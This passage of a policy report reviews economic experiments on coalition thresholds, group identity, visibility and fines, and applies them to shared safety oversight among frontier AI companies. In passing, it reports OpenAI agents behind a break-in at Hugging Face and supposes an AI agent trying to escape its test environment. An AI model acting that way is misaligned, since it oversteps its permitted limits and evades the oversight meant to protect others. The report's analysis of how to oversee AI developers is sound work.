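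Players could also use a veto as a bargaining move, but fairness better fits how vetoes changed over time. By giving up 3.3 tokens in one round, a player might push the outsider into joining, which would be worth about 8 extra tokens to each member in every later round. The total gain shrinks as fewer rounds remain, yet Dannenberg and Gallier report that players became more likely to reject incomplete schemes as the game went on.

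The option to form a scheme raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 tokens when the return was lower. When the return was higher, average contributions were 12.4 tokens without the option and 14.1 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups that failed to form a scheme contributed no more than groups that never had the option.

Something similar may happen between governments. When the United States withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2001, Australia's environment minister, Robert Hill, said he did not think the treaty would succeed without American participation. Kosfeld and colleagues cite this as an example of one country's absence weakening other countries' commitment, but a government that disliked the treaty would also have had reason to say this.

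### Does it help to require everyone?

Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, compared thresholds directly. They had 196 students in Hamburg play ten rounds of exactly the game in the table above, with no cost for the scheme. Nobody had a veto, and players who joined had to contribute all their tokens once enough others had joined.

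| Threshold | Rounds with a scheme | Rounds with all four as members | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| All four, then a second attempt with three | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

Players were less willing to join when the scheme could go ahead without them, so a lower threshold did not produce more schemes, even though it was easier to reach. The differences in how often schemes formed were small enough to be chance, but contributions were clearly lowest when only three members were needed.

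Allowing a second attempt also seems to have weakened the first. Players were less willing to join at the start when they knew that the group could fall back on three members, and fewer complete schemes formed. The drop in complete schemes is only weakly significant, but it is what one would expect if players don't take a threshold seriously when they know the group can lower it.

When three members were enough, about a third of rounds ended with three players contributing everything and a fourth contributing very little. Gerber and colleagues take this as evidence against Kosfeld's explanation and estimate that at most a third of players were strongly averse to inequality, but this comparison is weaker than it looks.

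The Hamburg players had to commit before they knew whether the fourth player would join, and some were probably hoping for a complete scheme. Players were less likely to join again after a round with only three members, so their tolerance of free riding was limited. Free riding was not especially profitable either. Players who stayed out when three members sufficed averaged 27.1 tokens, compared with 28.2 for all players when the threshold was four, because the scheme they hoped to exploit often failed to form.

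#### Thresholds in larger groups

The 2011 experiment on members who break the rules also compared two thresholds. *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, an earlier working paper (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008), describes the setup. Each of ten players could produce one unit of a good, which was worth 3 experimental dollars to every player and cost its producer 7. Members also paid about 8 each for enforcement, so a scheme needed at least six members to be worthwhile. If six players joined and all complied, each member earned about 11 dollars, compared with 8 if there was no scheme, while each outsider earned 26.

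The table combines their averages over all 13 rounds with the first-round and last-round figures that Dannenberg and Gallier give.

| | Threshold of six | Threshold of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Players joining, first round | 73% | 98% |
| Players joining, last round | 65% | 93% |
| Members complying, first round | 83% | 87% |
| Members complying, last round | 62% | 63% |
| Rounds in which the scheme took effect | 54% | 88% |
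| Average units produced, out of ten | 2.5 | 6.3 |

Requiring all ten players to join more than doubled production, almost entirely because more players joined and the scheme took effect more often. Compliance barely changed, averaging 68% with a threshold of six and 71% with ten. A threshold gives players a reason to join, but it gives members no further reason to comply once the scheme is running.

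The fall in compliance warrants some caution because it comes from comparing two single rounds with 40 players in each. When McEvoy and colleagues compared the first four rounds with the last four, they noted a drop in production with the threshold of six but reported none with the threshold of ten.

The theory predicted that costly enforcement would help because it raises the smallest number of members that makes a scheme worthwhile from three to six, so more players should join and produce. In practice, schemes with a threshold of three and free, perfect enforcement took effect 96% of the time and produced 4.1 units, compared with 2.5 units for the costly schemes with a threshold of six. Members who complied with the costly schemes earned 7.7 dollars on average, no better than with no scheme.

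Players seem to recognise the advantage of full membership. In a 2015 experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, which Dannenberg and Gallier describe, groups of six voted on how many of them had to join for the scheme to take effect. They chose to require all six 77% of the time, and when they did, the scheme took effect in 91% of cases.

### Lighter duties and penalties for outsiders

A scheme can also attract members by requiring less of them. In a 2014 experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, 40% of players were willing to join a scheme that required whatever contributions were best for its members as a whole. When the least ambitious member's proposal set the requirement, 64% were willing. Participation fell over time in both versions, to 29% and 48% respectively. Members under the weaker requirement contributed less than would have been best for them as a group. Gerber and colleagues, summarising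 this research, say that weaker requirements did not generally improve the overall result. A scheme may therefore have many signatories because it requires little of them.

Another approach is to make staying out less attractive. In the four-player game, an outsider gives up 12 tokens by becoming the fourth member. A penalty of more than 12 for staying out, or a members-only benefit worth more than 12, would therefore make joining worthwhile. For AI companies, the benefit might be cheaper insurance or access to shared safety research. Han and colleagues model a harsher penalty, in which committed companies cut corners when a rival refuses to commit.

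There is little direct evidence on penalties for outsiders. In McEvoy (2012), members and outsiders could pay to punish one another. Free-riding outsiders were as likely as members to punish a member who had broken a commitment. This makes sense because an outsider loses money when members stop contributing. An AI company outside a scheme might also be quick to publicise members' failures, but that would put pressure on the members and give the outsider no reason to join.

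Students may also be worse at organising such schemes than people who manage a shared resource for a living. *The endogenous formation of common pool resource coalitions* (Chávez, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on limiting harvests with fishers and students. The fishers formed coalitions more often and frequently paid for monitoring, which reduced poaching. The students rarely paid for monitoring, even when it was profitable, and those who joined coalitions were no better off on average than if access had been open to all.

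### When one refusal blocks everything

A threshold that requires everyone to join stops free riding by giving each player a veto. These vetoes matter more in larger groups. If each of ten players independently joins with a probability of 98%, all ten will join about 82% of the time. At 93%, this falls to about 48%. The 88% that McEvoy's groups reached is high by comparison, perhaps because players could watch the number of members grow while they were deciding.

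Those players also had identical interests. Each stood to gain from a complete scheme, so none had a financial reason to block it. But an AI company that thinks a disaster is unlikely, or hopes to overtake the leader, may prefer no scheme at all, and a threshold lets it get that outcome by refusing to join. Even a company that wants the scheme can threaten to stay out unless the others soften the rules.

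Differences between group members make agreement harder even when everyone could gain from it. In a 2005 experiment by Margreiter and colleagues, groups voted on how much of a shared resource each member could take. Groups whose members all had the same costs adopted a proposal 61% of the time, compared with 32% for groups whose members had different costs. The rules bound every member, so free riding by outsiders did not cause the gap.

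The three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI could make it conditional on every leading developer joining, but then Meta, whose chief executive has implied that the industry need not slow down together, could stop it by staying out. If the three go ahead alone, Meta and xAI will benefit from any reduction in risk without accepting the rules. Going ahead may still be worthwhile, as it is for three players in the four-player game, but the vetoes in Amsterdam suggest that some members could resent the free-riding enough to pull out.

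Treaties often use a threshold somewhere in between. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by at least 55 parties that accounted for at least 55% of the relevant emissions in 1990. This meant that a few large emitters could block it, but a country with low emissions could not do so alone. An AI agreement could similarly set its threshold as a share of the computing power that companies use to train advanced models. It would then take effect without the smaller developers, while the largest would know that it might fail if they stayed out.

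An agreement can have unanimous membership and still change little. About 150 countries signed the 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, asked whether such agreements achieve full cooperation or only record what countries would have done anyway. A threshold that included every leading AI developer could have the same problem, because the easiest way to get all of them to sign is to require only the tests they already run.

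## Does a common group identity make participants cooperate?

A shared oversight scheme can reduce risk only if its members are willing to make some real sacrifices. Companies might be more willing if they felt they belonged to the same group. Engineers who think of themselves as AI researchers first, and as employees of OpenAI or Google second, may trust a rival's safety team more and expect the same in return. In experiments, people usually cooperate more with members of their own group, but the effect is often modest and sometimes absent.

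### From coloured slips to real teams

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues sorted people into what psychologists call minimal groups, which are groups formed on trivial grounds, and asked them to divide rewards between other people. Participants gave more to members of their own group, even though they didn't know who the others were and gained nothing directly from their choices.

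People are less willing to favour their own group when it costs them money. *Social Identity, Group Behavior, and Teams*, a review by Charness and Chen (2020), describes a 2007 experiment in which players took a yellow or green slip of paper and then played games such as the prisoner's dilemma with someone holding either colour. Colour alone made no difference to cooperation. Cooperation doubled only when players with the same colour also received a share of one another's earnings, which added a financial reason to help.

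In *Managing diversity by creating team identity*, Eckel and Grossman (2005) created teams with weaker and stronger identities and had them play a repeated public goods game, which they framed as teamwork. They concluded that "just being identified with a team is, alone, insufficient to overcome self-interest" (quoted in Charness and Chen), but activities such as solving a problem as a group did raise cooperation. This evidence suggests that a shared label, such as membership of the Frontier Model Forum, would do little to stop a company that wanted to free ride. Joint work, like the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, is closer to what raised cooperation in the laboratory.

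### What favouritism is worth

Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, measured how much more people will sacrifice for members of their own group than for outsiders. Their 562 participants were mostly students at the University of Michigan. The experimenters left a control group undivided and sorted everyone else into groups, either by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky or by a random draw. In most versions, group members then spent ten minutes in an online chat, helping each other identify the painters of two more pictures. Finally, participants played a series of two-person games.

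Chen and Li assumed that people maximise a weighted average of the other player's earnings and their own:

$$u = w\,\pi_{\text{other}} + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{own}}$$

They estimated the weight *w* from players' choices in the control group and in the main version, which sorted people by their taste in paintings:

| | Other player is an outsider | No groups | Other player is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
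| Chooser is ahead | 0.323 | 0.427 | 0.474 |
| Chooser is behind | −0.112 | −0.049 | −0.008 |

By these estimates, a player who is ahead and will stay ahead would give up as many as 90 tokens to get an insider 100, but only about 48 to get an outsider the same amount. A player who is behind would give up about 10 tokens to make an outsider lose 100, but practically nothing to do the same to an insider.

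Dividing people into groups did not leave them better off overall. Pairs of insiders earned slightly more than pairs in the control group, though the difference could be due to chance, while pairs of outsiders earned clearly less. Only 39% of participants in the main version treated insiders and outsiders differently. The online chat raised people's reported attachment to their group by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, but it clearly changed behaviour in only one of 24 games. Friendly feelings between researchers at rival companies may therefore not reliably predict how they would treat each other.

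### Loyalty or expected reciprocity

People may favour their own group because they value its welfare, or because they expect its members to favour them in return. An AI company that values the group's welfare could keep cooperating even when companies cannot see what their rivals are doing, but one that expects reciprocity will stop once it suspects that its rivals have stopped.

Much of the evidence suggests that people favour their own group because they expect reciprocity. The review *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes Karp and colleagues' partial replication of Tajfel's experiment. Participants favoured members of their own group when their pay depended on what others gave them, but not when the experimenters paid them a fixed amount.

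Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled the results of many studies and found that people cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations (*d* = 0.32). If levels of cooperation follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person facing an insider would cooperate more than a randomly chosen person facing an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

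The size of the effect depended on the situation:

- It was 0.19 when players' earnings did not depend on each other, as when one person simply decides how much to give another. In games where earnings did depend on each other, such as the prisoner's dilemma, it was 0.42.
- It was larger when both players knew that they belonged to the same group than when only one of them knew.
- It was larger when players chose at the same time than when one moved first.

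Reciprocity can explain all of these differences. When both players choose at once, for instance, each has to guess what the other will do, and a shared group gives them a basis for the guess. But loyalty may also play a part, since people favoured insiders slightly (an effect of 0.19) even when they had little to gain from it. Balliet and colleagues concluded that favouritism comes from helping insiders rather than from hostility to outsiders, but in Chen and Li's study, outsiders did worse than people did when there were no groups.

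The Swiss army assigns new officers to platoons at random for four weeks of training, which allows a cleaner test of real groups. In *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (2006), Goette, Huffman and Meier had 116 officers play a prisoner's dilemma after three weeks. Each officer had 20 points to keep or pass to the other player, and passing doubled them. If both passed, each finished with 40 points, but if only one did, that officer finished with nothing and the other with 60.

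When the other player came from their own platoon, 69% of officers passed their points, compared with 50% when the player came from a different one. Officers expected 57% of their own platoon to pass, but only 41% of another platoon. Once the researchers accounted for these expectations, sharing a platoon made no significant difference. This is consistent with reciprocity, in which officers pass their points because they expect the other player to do the same. However, the researchers asked about expectations only after the games, so some officers may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had done.

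More recent studies find favouritism in many places but not everywhere. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, people favoured insiders in every country, and facing an insider multiplied the odds of a generous choice by 4.57. At that rate, someone who helps outsiders half the time would help insiders about 82% of the time. Participants who were generally more generous also discriminated more. By contrast, *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* reports no average favouritism between centres in a mentoring programme. In that study, 68% of people treated someone from their own centre the same as someone from another, and the rest split evenly between favouring their own centre and favouring the other.

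De Dreu et al. (2023) argue that people probably identify with a group because its members have cooperated, rather than cooperating because they identify with it. If so, AI companies would need to do some work together successfully before a common identity could help them cooperate.

### Rivalry between groups and within them

Competition with another team can make people work harder for their own. Sausgruber (2005), in *Testing for Team Spirit*, found that players contributed more when teams could see each other's performance, even though their financial incentives were unchanged. In *Adding Tournament to Tournament*, competition between teams also raised effort, but many members still free rode and effort declined over time. Effort did not decline when the experimenters also rewarded individuals within each team.

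At an AI company, working harder for the team may mean finishing the next model sooner. Employees' loyalty to their own company could therefore make mutual restraint among competitors harder.

Groups can also make people more aggressive towards outsiders. In the face-to-face version of the 2007 experiment that Charness and Chen describe, players visited the other group's room. Hosts played more aggressively when members of their own group were watching.

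Evidence on punishment is less consistent. In Chen and Li's games, players were about 13 percentage points less likely to punish an insider than an outsider for bad behaviour. But in a bargaining experiment by McLeish and Oxoby, which Chen and Li discuss, players punished insiders more than outsiders for unfair offers. Goette and colleagues let another 112 Swiss officers, whose platoons were not competing, deduct points from players in the prisoner's dilemma. These officers punished insiders and outsiders equally, but they punished defection more when its victim belonged to their own platoon. In a study of 525 officers by Goette, Huffman and colleagues (2010), *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment*, officers whose platoons were not competing also cooperated more with insiders and aimed their punishment at defectors.

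Chen and Li's result suggests that if companies in a shared scheme judged one another, they might excuse a fellow member for something they would condemn in an outsider. That would be a reason to have someone outside the group do the judging.

AI companies would also keep competing with one another inside any group they formed. *The Destructive Effect of Ingroup Competition on Ingroup Favoritism* compared people who had to compete with members of their own group with people who did not. Those who did not have to compete favoured their own group, scoring 23.8 on the researchers' measure, while those who did favoured outsiders, scoring −17.1. How strongly people identified with their group made no clear difference. This experiment is probably the closest of these to the position of AI developers, who would share an identity as an industry while competing for the same customers and staff.

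### Which group do AI employees identify with?

An AI researcher belongs to a company, a research community and a country. Charness and Chen note that people's surroundings influence which identity they act on, and that people find it easier to follow a group's norms when they benefit financially. In a public goods experiment they describe, players contributed far more after solving word puzzles in teams. But when players could choose whom to play with, those with more money preferred other rich players to their former teammates. This suggests that AI researchers are much more likely to act as members of the company, which pays their salaries, than as members of the research community.

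Still, many employees have publicly taken the same side as their competitors' staff. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" drew 1,134 signatures on the day it appeared, July 28, 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), all the signatories worked at companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) noted in a blog post that the number had reached 1,324 by August 2.

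Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the letter as a single sentence and lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow AI development in case it ever became necessary, so CNN's headline seems to go too far.

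The letter is good evidence that people at competing companies share a concern. They also learned from it that their counterparts were concerned, which should help if cooperation depends on expecting others to cooperate too. But the letter came only a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories may have been reacting to that incident rather than expressing a lasting loyalty to researchers elsewhere.

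The signatures are much weaker evidence that the companies would accept shared oversight, because signing commits nobody to delay a model or admit an inspector. The signatories also selected themselves, so we can infer little from their number about the views of colleagues who did not sign.

Above all, staff do not set company policy. Meta employees signed the letter, yet seven weeks later Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down together. Amodei and Pachocki have far more influence than most signatories, but even they have to work with boards and investors, and groups tend to make more selfish decisions than individuals do. OpenAI did respond as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. It said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace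 it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on the tools, but it did not commit to slowing down.

An earlier letter shows the same gap between staff and management. In "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged both companies to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic* reports that they wanted their employers to refuse the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. They accused officials of playing the companies off against each other: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Meanwhile, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

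National identity could help or hinder cooperation. In the same week that he signed "Pacing the Frontier", Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States, as Willison reports. A common foreign rival might unite American developers, but it could also lead them to see building faster as their duty to the country.

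## Does it help if everyone can see who complied?

A company that feels little loyalty to its rivals may still care what they and the public think of it. A shared oversight scheme could use this by publishing how well each member follows the rules. But members could then see that others are free riding, or become less willing to admit mistakes.

Anonymity in such a scheme can mean any of three things:

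- Members don't know who the other members are.
- Members don't know which of them contributed what.
- Outsiders, such as customers and governments, can't tell which member contributed what.

The leading AI companies know who their rivals are, but they know much less about how much safety work each one does. The public usually knows even less.

### Faces and amounts

*Public goods experiments without confidentiality* (Andreoni and Petrie, 2004) separates the effect of knowing who the other players are from the effect of knowing what each of them gave. Students in Wisconsin played a public goods game in groups of five, with 20 tokens each per round. They played 40 rounds, changing groups every eight. Everyone saw the group's total. Some players also saw photographs of the other members, some saw a list of individual contributions without photographs, and some saw each contribution under the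 contributor's photograph.

| What players saw besides the total | Average contribution | How often players gave nothing | How often players gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3% | 39.8% | 7.3% |
| Individual amounts | 26.9% | 46.3% | 9.8% |
| Photographs | 39.5% | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| Photographs with amounts | 48.1% | 21.9% | 20.0% |

Showing photographs and contribution amounts together raised average contributions by 59% compared with the standard game. Neither made a statistically clear difference alone, but the experiment could have missed a modest effect of photographs because only 20 students played the standard game. Even when both were shown, contributions fell from 55% in the first round with a new group to 27% in the eighth.

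Seeing free riding without knowing who is responsible can discourage others from contributing. Andreoni and Petrie called students laggards if they usually opened by giving five tokens or fewer, and leaders if they usually opened by giving 15 or more. When players saw amounts but not faces, 37.5% were laggards, compared with 5% when they saw both. In the version without faces, four-fifths of the groups had more laggards than leaders. Players who were neither gave 27% of their tokens in those groups, compared with 84% in groups with more leaders.

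Suppose an AI standards body announced that two of its six members had failed an audit, but didn't name them. The other four would learn that some of their rivals weren't complying, and the two that failed would face no consequences. Members who cooperate only if others do might then do less. Naming the two would at least give them a reason to improve.

How the body reports results matters too. In another version, players saw only whether each person had given 0–14 tokens or 15–20. The share of contributions at exactly 15 tokens rose from 12% to 32%, while average contributions hardly changed. AI companies graded only as passing or failing would probably also aim for the pass mark, so a low pass mark might lead the more careful companies to do less.

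Andreoni and Petrie also let some players choose whether to contribute openly or anonymously. Almost all of the money went in openly, and one player explained that people would assume anyone who didn't contribute openly had kept the money. If a few AI companies published their audit results, customers might become suspicious of the others in the same way.

Rege and Telle (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Social Norms*, tested the effect of visibility on 80 students in Oslo, who each took part once in a group of ten. Each student privately divided 150 kroner between a personal envelope and one for the group. The experimenters doubled the group's money and shared it equally. In one version, they mixed the group envelopes before writing the amounts on a blackboard, so the students could see one another and the amounts but not who had given what. In the other, each student opened their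 own group envelope in front of everyone and wrote the amount on the board.

In the experiment reported in *The impact of social approval and framing on cooperation* (Rege and Telle, 2004), opening the contribution envelopes in public raised average contributions from 34% to 68%. When the instructions called the group a "community" and used words like "free ride", opening them in public raised contributions from 55% to 77%. The published abstract claims a significant increase only from visibility, not from the wording.

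The students were strangers, could not talk and left the room one at a time, so they had little to fear except silent disapproval. That was enough to turn many partial contributors into full ones, but about as many students as before gave nothing. An earlier experiment by Gächter and Fehr, which Rege and Telle discuss, found that revealing identities and contributions made no clear difference among strangers but did among people who knew each other a little.

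### Names on a sign-up sheet

*Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) tested visibility outside the laboratory, with help from the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. The utility wanted residents to let it install a switch that would turn down their air conditioning when the grid was under strain. This is a real public good, because everyone on the grid benefits from fewer blackouts, while only those who sign up put up with a warmer home.

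The researchers delivered letters to residents of 15 homeowners' associations and posted sign-up sheets in shared spaces, usually by the mailboxes, for three to ten days. Residents had to write their name and unit number on some sheets, but on others they wrote only a personal code that did not identify them to their neighbours. The residents did not know they were in an experiment.

Among the 1,408 residents whose letters presented the programme as a public good, 3.0% signed up when the sheets used codes and 8.8% when they showed names. Visibility nearly tripled participation, but more than nine in ten residents still didn't join.

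The researchers also offered some residents $25 for signing up, which the utility had expected to work much better than visibility. The payment raised participation by only about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the named sheets. The article's abstract says visibility had over four times the effect of the payment, but its results section says over seven times. *Powering Up with Indirect Reciprocity in a Large-Scale Field Experiment* (2014), a reprint, gives nearly seven. The researchers also estimated that the utility would have needed to pay $174 to match the named sheets, if every extra dollar had the same effect. But $25 seems to have been too little to interest most people, so the experiment doesn't establish that reputation generally motivates people more than money does. An AI company deciding whether to delay a model may have billions of dollars at stake.

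Yoeli and colleagues argue that residents were protecting their reputations. If so, visibility should matter most to people who meet their neighbours often and expect to stay. The sign-up rates fit this:

| Residents | Coded sheet | Named sheet |
|---|---|---|
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

Apartment residents and owners may differ from other residents in ways unrelated to reputation, but the pattern became stronger when the researchers adjusted for ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use. Sheets in apartment buildings also tended to hang in more conspicuous places.

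A further test is less convincing. Another 1,005 residents got letters that didn't mention any public benefit, and visibility had a smaller effect on them, raising sign-ups from 6.1% to 8.6%. The researchers expected this, because neighbours have no reason to disapprove of someone who turns down an ordinary product. But the sign-up rate on the named sheets was about the same with either letter. The effect was smaller mostly because more people signed up on the coded sheets when the letter didn't mention a public benefit, and concern for reputation doesn't explain that.

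### Who is watching, and what they can do

Most studies find smaller effects than these. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018) combined 134 results from 117 papers in *Does observability affect prosociality?* and found an average correlation of 0.14 between being observed and helping others. As a rough guide, if half of all people cooperate, a correlation of this size means that about 57% of people who are observed cooperate, compared with 43% of those who are not.

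The average conceals large differences between kinds of study:

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| Can a choice affect how others treat the person later? | Yes: 0.25 | No: 0.12 |
| Do people interact repeatedly? | Yes: 0.27 | No: 0.11 |
| Where did the study take place? | Laboratory: 0.17 | Elsewhere: 0.08 |
| Who was watching? | Observers outside the game: 0.35 | Other participants: 0.15 |

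Visibility seems to work better when it has consequences and when people will meet again. This is encouraging for AI companies, which deal with the same rivals, customers and officials year after year. The strong effect of outside observers suggests that publishing results may do more than sharing them among members. However, that effect comes from only 12 studies, some of which had the observer stand right behind the participant. When Bradley and colleagues tested these factors together, only repeated interaction made a clear difference.

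The evidence is weakest for reminders of being watched when nobody is watching, such as pictures of eyes. Bradley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.10 for such cues, but their analysis also included other methods, such as sentence puzzles that made people think about being in public. They note that meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues, which covered only images of eyes, found no overall effect on generosity. An AI company is even less likely to respond to a symbolic monitor, because its lawyers will know what the monitor can see and publish.

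Even real observers have little influence if they don't act on what they see. In an American experiment that Yoeli and colleagues describe, players contributed a lot to a public good when their partners in a later game could see what they had given. Romanian students in the same experiment did not, because their partners didn't treat free riders any worse. *Helping in humans and other animals* notes that evidence that people care about their reputation doesn't show that others reward a good one. Some people do reward it, though. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) created profiles on a website where members do each other free favours, and found that members were more likely to help a stranger whose profile showed a history of helping.

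### When a good reputation doesn't pay

Bad publicity has sometimes changed what AI companies do. In 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, and OpenAI then removed the clauses. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and models how far the media could keep AI development safe without government regulation.

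In their model, developers choose whether to make a safe product, which costs them *c* extra, and earn *b* from each user who adopts their product. Users gain from a safe product and lose from an unsafe one, but can't tell them apart. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow free media that guess at random, or pay for investigative media that are right with probability *q*. As in the models from Han's group, developers and users copy successful strategies.

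If every user follows the investigative media, a safe developer earns *qb* − *c* on average, because the media recommend its product with probability *q*. An unsafe developer earns (1 − *q*)*b*, because the media sometimes recommend its product by mistake. Safety therefore pays only if

$$(2q-1)\,b > c$$

The researchers use *b* = 0.4 for the benefit of being reported safe and *c* = 0.1 for the cost of safety. If reporting is right 90% of the time, a safe developer earns 0.26 and an unsafe one 0.04. If reporting is right only 60% of the time, the safe developer earns 0.14 and the unsafe one 0.16, because reputation is then too unreliable to make up for the cost of safety.

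The cost of information matters too. In one example, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.05 for reliable reporting. Under the model's payoffs, the reporting is worth paying for only if about 30% to 88% of developers are safe. If fewer are safe, users do better to avoid AI altogether. If more are safe, they do better to trust every product and save the money, which lets unsafe developers return.

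The simulations therefore often go in cycles. Good reporting makes developers safer, users stop checking the reports, unsafe developers return, and users then start paying for reporting again. From about 39% of starting points, the market instead collapses, with every developer unsafe and nobody using AI. In simulations where developers and users occasionally try new strategies at random, the market can recover.

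A shared auditor could save customers from investigating each company themselves and give them more accurate information. But the auditor would have to examine every company equally closely, so that a company like Anthropic doesn't look worse than its rivals merely because it gives evaluators more access. The evaluators' right to publish matters too, because letting a company remove bad findings lowers *q*.

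Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also assume in their model that an unsafe product harms its user, and they acknowledge that they leave out wider harms. Customers have a good reason to avoid a chatbot that leaks their conversations, but much less reason to avoid a useful one whose developer is taking risks with everybody else's safety. Reputation may therefore do least to reduce the catastrophic risks that shared oversight is meant to address, unless governments, investors or employees also react.

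### When confidentiality works better

Publicity can discipline people only for what others find out, and it gives them a reason to hide the rest. The Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses this by letting American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses in confidence.

The system began after a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia because its crew had misunderstood a clearance to descend. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake at the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. NASA, the space agency, took over collecting the reports in 1976, because pilots would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could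 suspend their licences.

NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, and it also waives the penalty for a violation it discovers in some other way, if the person:

- broke the rule inadvertently rather than deliberately;
- reported it to NASA within ten days;
- has no other violation on record from the previous five years.

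The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still formally find that a violation took place.

NASA has received more than two million reports through the system and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Analysts use the reports to warn airlines and airports about hazards such as confusing procedures. It is hard to establish how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons. The reports also don't show how common a problem is, since people choose what to report and have the most reason to report when they fear a penalty.

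Confidentiality can also help a group find out how many of its members really want to cooperate. A free rider may contribute just to look good if everyone can see who contributes, so a high total is better evidence of goodwill when contributions are anonymous and only the total is public. AI companies could, for instance, vote secretly on whether they would accept a common limit, and a trusted third party could announce only the number in favour. But a secret vote isn't binding, so a company could vote yes and then refuse to join.

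### What AI companies should publish

Audit results and incident reports need different disclosure rules. An auditor can find out whether a company's safeguards work without relying on the company to admit failures, so naming the company gives it a reason to fix them. But often only the people involved know about a near miss. If an AI agent tries to break out of its test environment and fails, the engineer who noticed may be the only source, and could keep quiet for fear of headlines or dismissal.

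A scheme could copy aviation's exceptions. It would protect reports of near misses and honest mistakes, but not reports of deliberate violations or of incidents that harmed outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Otherwise, a company could use a confidential report to keep a serious failure from the public.

Aviation's confidential reporting system would be hard to copy in AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and a few technical details might reveal which of them filed a report. To hide the source, the reporting body might have to combine several incidents or delay publication, which would make the warnings less useful to other developers.

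The other difficulty is that the FAA can reward pilots for reporting by waiving its own penalties. A private standards body can't promise that a state won't sue, as California sued OpenAI, or that a court won't demand the reports as evidence. Governments would have to provide that protection by law. A private body could more easily get its members to promise not to punish employees who report in good faith. Even this would go beyond OpenAI's terms with Apollo, under which employees OpenAI has not approved can't raise concerns in private.

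## What kind of enforcement keeps members compliant?

If customers care little about the risks a company takes with other people's safety, bad publicity won't make it follow the rules, so a scheme may need penalties. A penalty deters a selfish member only if the member expects to lose more from it than cheating brings in. With *G* as the gain from cheating, *p* as the chance of detection and *F* as the fine, this means

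$$pF > G, \quad\text{or}\quad F > \frac{G}{p}$$

In the four-player game, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20. To deter this, the fine must exceed 12 tokens if detection is certain, 15 if it is 80% likely and 60 if it is 20% likely.

Wrongly fining honest members raises the required fine further. If an inspector fines them with probability *q*, honesty lowers the risk of a fine only from *p* to *q*, so the fine must exceed *G*/(*p* − *q*). With an 80% chance of fining a cheat and a 20% chance of fining an honest player, the fine must exceed 20 tokens. At that level, honest players would lose an average of 4 tokens a round to fines.

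A fine that is small compared with a company's revenue usually does little to deter violations, because the gain from breaking a rule tends to grow with revenue. Suppose a developer takes in $40 billion a year, and skipping a safety test lets it release a model a month early, adding $400 million in revenue and $200 million in profit. If the chance of detection is 80%, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. A $10 million fine would pay for many inspections, but the company could treat it as a business expense.

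A fine set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the company. But when detection is unlikely, a fine large enough to deter a violation may be more than the company can pay, so better inspection may be the only deterrent. And perhaps no fine would deter an executive who believes that the first company to build human-level AI will decide the fate of humanity.

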